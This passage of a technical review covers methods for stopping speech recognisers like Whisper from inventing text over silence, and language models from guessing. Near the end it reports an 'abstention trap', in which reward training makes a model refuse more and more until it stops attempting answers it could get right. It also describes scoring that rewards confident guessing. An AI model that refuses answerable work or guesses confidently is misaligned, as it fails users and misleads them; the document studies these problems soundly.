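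Among the corrected transcripts, 51.5% of those from synthetic speech were faithful, compared with 17.3% of those from human recordings. Replacing a fluent translation or reply with an ordinary error can still be an improvement, because a misheard word gives the reader some idea of what the speaker said, which the translation or reply may hide completely.

On normal speech, the method changed word error rates by about a tenth of a percentage point at most. This result depends on the limit in the first step. When the researchers removed it and used the sound score to choose from the whole vocabulary, Qwen3-ASR's word error rate rose by more than 600 points. The score measures how well a token fits the audio but contains little information about which word should come next.

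With the limit in place, the method changed only 4.0% of Qwen3-ASR's tokens in the failure tests, because usually just one token was probable enough to keep. The method therefore can't correct a mistake when the model gives the wrong token nearly all the probability.

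## Can a model be trained or edited to say nothing when there is nothing to report?

Decoding methods can only work with the probabilities that a model gives them. Further training can change those probabilities, and so can editing the network's activations while it runs. Both can make Whisper produce much less text when given noise, but it is hard to keep it from leaving out speech as well. Text models that learn to answer "I don't know" have a similar problem.

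### Training on silence labelled as empty

The simplest method is to train the recogniser further on recordings without speech, each paired with an empty transcript. Whisper's original training data probably contained few such examples.

Mesolitica, a Malaysian group, included non-speech audio when it adapted Whisper's turbo model to Malay. Zolkepli compared the adapted model with OpenAI's models. For the last row of the table, a synthetic voice spoke phrases that Whisper often invents, in 83 languages.

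| Test | Large-v3 | Turbo | Mesolitica's turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote words over silence | 61.9% | 59.5% | 16.7% |
| Wrote words over other non-speech sounds | 89.9% | 80.7% | 9.3% |
| Recovered a phrase that the voice spoke | 69.8% | 68.0% | 41.1% |

Mesolitica's model also wrote nothing for 58% of clips that contained repeated speech. Zolkepli concludes that training had made the model less likely to write anything, more than it had taught the model to recognise silence.

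Training can stop a model from transcribing silence as "thank you" by shifting its prior, but this can also make it miss real speech. In the earlier example, the prior favoured "thank you" over an empty transcript by 5 to 1, and a silent recording favoured the empty one by only 4 to 1. A mumbled "thank you" might favour the phrase by 8 to 1. If training shifts the prior to 20 to 1 for the empty transcript, then by Bayes' rule the model handles silence correctly but also drops the mumbled phrase, by 20 to 8. If training instead teaches the model that silence favours the empty transcript by 100 to 1, the prior can stay as it was. The empty transcript then wins by 20 to 1 when the recording is silent, and the phrase wins by 40 to 1 when someone mumbles it.

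The comparison doesn't prove that training on silence caused the lost phrases, though. Mesolitica was adapting its models to Malay, and the two that Zolkepli tested became nearly useless in most other languages. The older one was less quiet over silence (35.7%) but recovered even fewer phrases (31.3%), so part of the loss is probably due to the models forgetting other languages.

### Adding recordings where someone says the phrase

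Zolkepli then ran a better-controlled test by fine-tuning 33 matched pairs of large-v3 models. Both models in a pair were trained with the same settings and on the same clips of silence, noise, music and ordinary speech. One was also trained on 22,845 synthetic clips in which a voice actually says a stock phrase, such as "thank you for watching". That model had to write the phrase for some clips and nothing for others, and only the sound distinguished the two kinds of clip.

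Adding the spoken phrases reduced how often the model wrote words for real voice-free recordings in 31 of the 33 pairs, and raised the share of phrases it recovered in 32. The first result is more informative because the models trained without the phrases had a higher share of training clips with empty transcripts, 77% compared with 47%. If training had only changed how readily the model wrote words, those models should have written words less often. Instead, 28 of the 33 still wrote words on over 90% of the voice-free recordings.

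Zolkepli's best model comes from one of the two exceptional pairs, in which the spoken phrases made the model less quiet.

| | Large-v3 | Without spoken phrases | With spoken phrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote words over voice-free recordings | 99.9% | 15.0% | 47.8% |
| Recovered spoken phrases | 69.8% | 51.1% | 82.7% |
| Word error rate, English audiobooks | 3.5% | 4.1% | 4.1% |
| Average character error rate, 58 languages | 30.5% | 68.0% | 39.8% |

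The best model wrote words on one of the 42 silent clips (2.4%). The 47.8% comes from a harsher test. Zolkepli chose those recordings because large-v3 had written words where a voice activity detector found no speech. Even so, a model that writes words on nearly half of them still needs a detector to filter its input.

All 66 models did worse than large-v3 across the 58 languages, while most kept their accuracy on English audiobooks. Testing only in English would therefore have missed the main drawback. Choosing models by training loss would also have favoured the worse ones, because loss was usually lower without the spoken phrases, as an empty transcript is easy to predict.

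The spoken phrases added speech in dozens of languages to a mix whose ordinary speech was Malay, so some of the benefit may come from having more speech of any kind. The experiment didn't test this by training on an equal number of ordinary sentences in the same languages. The phrase test also used the same kind of synthetic voice as the training clips, which may have inflated the recovery figures.

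### Retraining or replacing attention heads

Training a model only on non-speech audio can make it fail at transcribing speech. Wang and colleagues trained Whisper large-v3's entire decoder on 105 hours of non-speech audio paired with empty transcripts. The model then wrote text on only 0.01% of the UrbanSound8K clips of city noise, but its word error rate on audiobooks was 100%, the score a recogniser gets when it writes nothing.

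Calm-Whisper, their remedy, changes a smaller part of the decoder. They switched off the self-attention heads one number at a time, from 0 to 19, and measured how often Whisper still wrote text over the city noise. Switching off heads 1, 6 and 11 together lowered this rate from 99.97% to 24.10%, but raised the word error rate on clean audiobooks from 2.12% to 3.57%. They therefore switched these heads back on and retrained only them on the non-speech audio. After five passes through the data, Whisper wrote text over the noise 15.51% of the time, and its word error rate was 2.19%.

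The paper's figure of three heads out of 20 counts heads per decoder layer, so across 32 layers the researchers retrained 96 heads out of 640. They chose the heads and the number of passes using the same city noise on which they report the result, so the rate on new kinds of noise may be higher.

Zolkepli's results differ from Calm-Whisper's on which layers to train. When the training data included the spoken phrases and only the attention layers were trained, Whisper still wrote words for at least 76% of the voice-free recordings. Also training the feed-forward layers, which process each position separately, lowered the rate in all 15 comparisons. The two papers used different recordings and training methods, and Calm-Whisper's training included no speech to push the model back towards writing words, so comparing them can't show which layers matter most.

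Repetition loops seem to depend on a different part of the decoder. Glazer and colleagues collected 102 English and Japanese clips that made Whisper loop. They then replaced the output of one part of the decoder at a time, either with zeros or with that part's output for a clip that caused no loop. Changing self-attention or the feed-forward layers had no measurable effect. Changing cross-attention, which brings information from the encoded audio into the decoder, greatly reduced repetition, and changing a single cross-attention head in layer 18 suppressed 78.1% of the repetitions.

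This fits the idea that a looping decoder has lost its place in the recording. But suppressing a loop doesn't make the remaining text correct. The paper's main results also don't show how this edit affects ordinary speech, so its suggestion that developers could target the head "without degrading core performance" still needs testing.

### Steering with a sparse autoencoder

Steering changes a model's activations during transcription without changing its weights. Aparin and colleagues steer Whisper's encoder with a sparse autoencoder. This separate network rewrites each activation as a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, and can turn the list back into an approximate activation. Researchers hope that each number in the list corresponds to one recognisable property. For Whisper large-v3, the list has 10,240 numbers, of which 50 are nonzero at a time.

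The method has four steps:

1. Train a linear classifier on these lists to separate non-speech clips whose text passes Whisper's rejection rule from clips whose text the rule discards.
2. Pick the ten numbers to which the classifier gives the most weight.
3. During transcription, shift those ten numbers away from the values that predict hallucination, by several times their average size.
4. Turn the list back into an activation and return it to the encoder.

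Applying this at two layers lowered large-v3's hallucination rate on 26,963 non-speech recordings from 86.88% to 27.33%. But the word error rate rose from 2.11% to 3.70% on clean audiobooks and from 4.02% to 7.58% on harder ones. In Chinese, the character error rate on the FLEURS collection rose from 9.29% to 59.92%.

Steering only the last layer gave almost the same hallucination rate, 29.03%, with error rates of 2.38% and 4.87% on the audiobooks. That looks like the better setting for English, but the error rate on Chinese was still high, at 42.87%. The autoencoder itself causes part of this error, since passing activations through it without steering raised the Chinese error rate to 19.09% on average across layers. Aparin and colleagues suggest this is because the autoencoder wasn't trained on Chinese speech.

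### Projecting away from hallucination

Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala edit the decoder instead. They compared its activations for non-speech clips that produced text with those for clips that Whisper correctly rejected, and found the few directions along which the two groups differed most. Projection removes whatever part of an activation lies along those directions:

new activation = h − α × (part of h along the chosen directions)

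If h were (3, 4) and the chosen direction were the first axis, projection with α = 1 would leave (0, 4). For large-v3, the researchers removed four directions at layer 28.

Applying the projection to every recording makes the transcription of speech worse, so the program uses a gate. Whisper first transcribes the recording normally, and the program applies the projection and transcribes again only if the no-speech probability is at least 0.05. Across three sizes of Whisper and three sound collections, the average hallucination rate fell from 31.31% to 3.74% with the gate, and to 2.44% when the projection was applied to every recording.

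The gate reduces how often speech is rejected as silence, but doesn't eliminate these errors. Large-v3 rejected 10.50% of clean audiobook recordings without the gate and 2.86% with it, compared with 0.04% for the original model. Even with the gate, the medium-sized model rejected 9.97% of the harder recordings.

A voice activity detector did nearly as well at preventing hallucinations, with fewer errors on real speech. WhisperX, which uses one, had an average hallucination rate of 5.24% on the same collections with large-v3, compared with 4.09% for gated projection. It didn't reject any speech, and its word error rate on clean audiobooks was 2.67%, compared with 6.17% for projection. Projection works by raising the no-speech probability, so it relies on Whisper's rejection rule and would probably help much less in a serving program without that rule.

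The next table compares the edits on large-v3. The second column gives the share of UrbanSound8K clips for which the model still produced text, and the others give word error rates on audiobooks.

| Edit | City noise with text | Clean speech | Harder speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch off three heads per layer | 99.97% → 24.10% | 2.12% → 3.57% | 4.07% → 5.98% |
| Retrain those heads | 99.97% → 15.51% | 2.12% → 2.19% | 4.07% → 4.13% |
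| Steer the last encoder layer | 95.98% → 30.68% | 2.11% → 2.38% | 4.02% → 4.87% |
| Steer two encoder layers | 95.98% → 19.88% | 2.11% → 3.70% | 4.02% → 7.58% |
| Project, with gate | 76.08% → 2.74% | 4.06% → 6.17% | 5.87% → 6.57% |
| Project every recording | 76.08% → 0.87% | 4.06% → 12.95% | 5.87% → 13.13% |

The papers discard text by different rules, which is why their starting rates differ and why their final rates aren't directly comparable. Retraining the heads did the least harm to the transcription of English audiobooks, but these are clear recordings of people reading. Neither Wang and colleagues nor Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala tested other languages, where steering and Zolkepli's training did the most damage, or checked whether Whisper can still transcribe a short "thank you" that someone actually says.

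### Training a model to prefer the real audio

Contrastive decoding compares real and damaged recordings while the model generates its answer. In *Hallucination Reduction for LLM-Based Audio Understanding via Multimodal Direct Preference Optimization*, Cosgrove, Grace and Wang (2026) made this comparison during training instead, using Qwen2-Audio. They damaged the recordings by reversing them, adding noise or removing parts.

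For each correct answer, let the gain be the log of its probability under the model in training divided by its probability under the original model. The new part of the training penalty is

penalty = −log σ(β × (gain with real audio − gain with distorted audio))

The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β sets the strength, here 0.2. If the original model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.5 with either recording, the penalty starts at 0.69. If training raises the probability to 0.8 with both recordings, the gains cancel and the penalty stays the same. If training raises it to 0.8 with the first recording and lowers it to 0.2 with the second, the penalty falls to 0.56. The model therefore can't reduce this penalty just by learning which answers are common.

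The method has two other terms. One rewards the model for preferring the correct answer to a wrong one, and the other keeps the correct answer from becoming less probable than it was in the original model. Accuracy rose from 56.0% to 70.0% on multiple-choice questions about sounds, and from 55.6% to 83.0% on yes-or-no questions about whether a sound occurred. Contrastive decoding reached 76.7% on the yes-or-no questions.

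Most of the gain seems to come from ordinary training on the benchmark's questions. On the multiple-choice validation set, the full method scored 71.4%, and removing the comparison between recordings lowered the score only to 68.9%. The margin over contrastive decoding is also hard to interpret, because that method had no training on the yes-or-no questions. Testing the trained model without audio would help show how much it had learned to use the audio.

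The method also doesn't teach the model what to write when the audio is useless. It makes the correct answer less likely when the recording is distorted, but it never rewards the model for declining to answer. Cosgrove and colleagues plan to extend the method to open-ended writing, such as descriptions of sounds.

### Why tests reward guessing

For a text model, the counterpart of an empty transcript is "I don't know". *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that the usual tests discourage this answer. Most tests give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. A guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average and "I don't know" earns none, so guessing is better however small p is. Of the ten popular benchmarks the paper reviews, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave partial credit at most.

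Word error rate has a similar flaw. It counts a wrong word and a missing word as one error each, so guessing at a spoken word scores no worse than leaving it out.

Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold t, and taking off t/(1 − t) points for each error. Answering is then worthwhile when

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) > 0

which simplifies to p > t. With a threshold of 0.5 an error costs 1 point, with 0.75 it costs 3, and with 0.9 it costs 9. (The 2025 paper prints 2 for the middle case, but the formula gives 3.)

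In a later *Nature* paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested this by giving 4,326 factual questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They also tried a simple safeguard, in which the model answers twice and declines if the two answers disagree. It reduced both errors and accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it. When the prompt stated the scoring rule, the safeguard improved the score at every error penalty they tested.

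All four models declined more often when the prompt gave a higher threshold, but not often enough. When the penalty for an error was 3 or 9 points, each model scored below zero without the safeguard, so it would have done better by never answering.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* concludes that hallucinations are not inevitable, because models can decline to answer when they are uncertain. That is true in principle, but a model that always declined would also avoid hallucinating. The arithmetic shows that accuracy scores favour guessing, but it can't show how much of today's hallucination those scores cause. Experiments that change the reward during training give more direct evidence.

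### Rewarding "I don't know" in training

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, compared two rewards. One gave 1 point for a correct answer and −1 for anything else. The other gave 1 for a correct answer, 0 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer. Three-way rewards like the second go back at least to Godin and colleagues in 2019, according to *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026).

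In both versions, the model writes several answers to a question, and training makes those with an above-average reward more likely. The two-way reward gives the same score for a wrong answer as for declining to answer, while the three-way reward gives a higher score for declining.

The researchers also tried the closest counterpart to training on empty transcripts. They sampled 256 answers to each training question and, if none was right, made "I don't know" the correct answer. The table shows results averaged over four sets of questions. In the remaining cases, the model declined to answer.

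| Training | Qwen2.5-7B, no documents: correct | Wrong | Llama 3.1 8B, with documents: correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.7% | 61.4% | 37.7% | 54.1% |
| "I don't know" as the correct answer | 9.8% | 11.3% | 40.1% | 48.8% |
| Two-way reward | 28.6% | 70.6% | 52.2% | 47.7% |
| Three-way reward | 18.6% | 12.9% | 44.4% | 18.8% |

The two-way reward almost eliminated "I don't know" answers, as expected from Kalai and colleagues' argument, and Qwen gave wrong answers more often than before. Labelling the hard questions with "I don't know" made Qwen give that answer more often, but it also lost more than half its correct answers, much as Mesolitica's model lost real phrases. When Llama was given documents, the labels barely changed its share of wrong answers.

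The three-way reward did best overall. Compared with the two-way reward, it reduced Llama's wrong answers by 28.9 percentage points but also reduced its correct answers by 7.8 points. That tradeoff is good if a wrong answer does as much harm as a correct answer does good, and better in medicine, where a wrong answer may do far more harm.

The same reward can also train a model to stop answering. *KARL* (2026) reports that early in training, most of the groups of answers that affected abstention contained only wrong answers and refusals. Refusals scored highest in those groups, so the model refused more and more, until it stopped trying answers that might have been right. The paper calls this an "abstention trap". Once every answer in a group is a refusal, every reward equals the group's average, so the model learns nothing from that group. Wei and colleagues used the same three rewards without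 this problem, perhaps because their models were right more often at the start.

Some researchers adjust the reward for declining to answer. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), a paper on models that search the web, gives 1 point for a correct answer and none for a wrong one. It sets the reward for declining at 1 minus the model's estimated chance of being right on that question, then lowers that reward if the model declines too often and raises it if the model declines too rarely. Without that adjustment, answering has the higher expected reward when the estimated chance of being right is above one half.

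*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) goes further and gives "I don't know" the same reward as a correct answer. A model could then earn the full reward by never answering, but Qwen3-8B declined 55.2% of the questions in PopQA, a general knowledge test, and 27.5% of those in GPQA, a difficult science test. Its accuracy fell by less than 15% in relative terms. According to the paper, the model kept its confident answers because that was the easiest way to earn the reward while changing little.

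That protection may not always hold. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) argues that a model that has learned to refuse can also avoid the usual penalty for drifting from its original behaviour. Its remedy resembles a method by Damani and colleagues, who reward a model both for correct answers and for stating its confidence accurately. A program can then withhold any answer whose stated confidence is too low for the task, so the model doesn't have to learn when to refuse.
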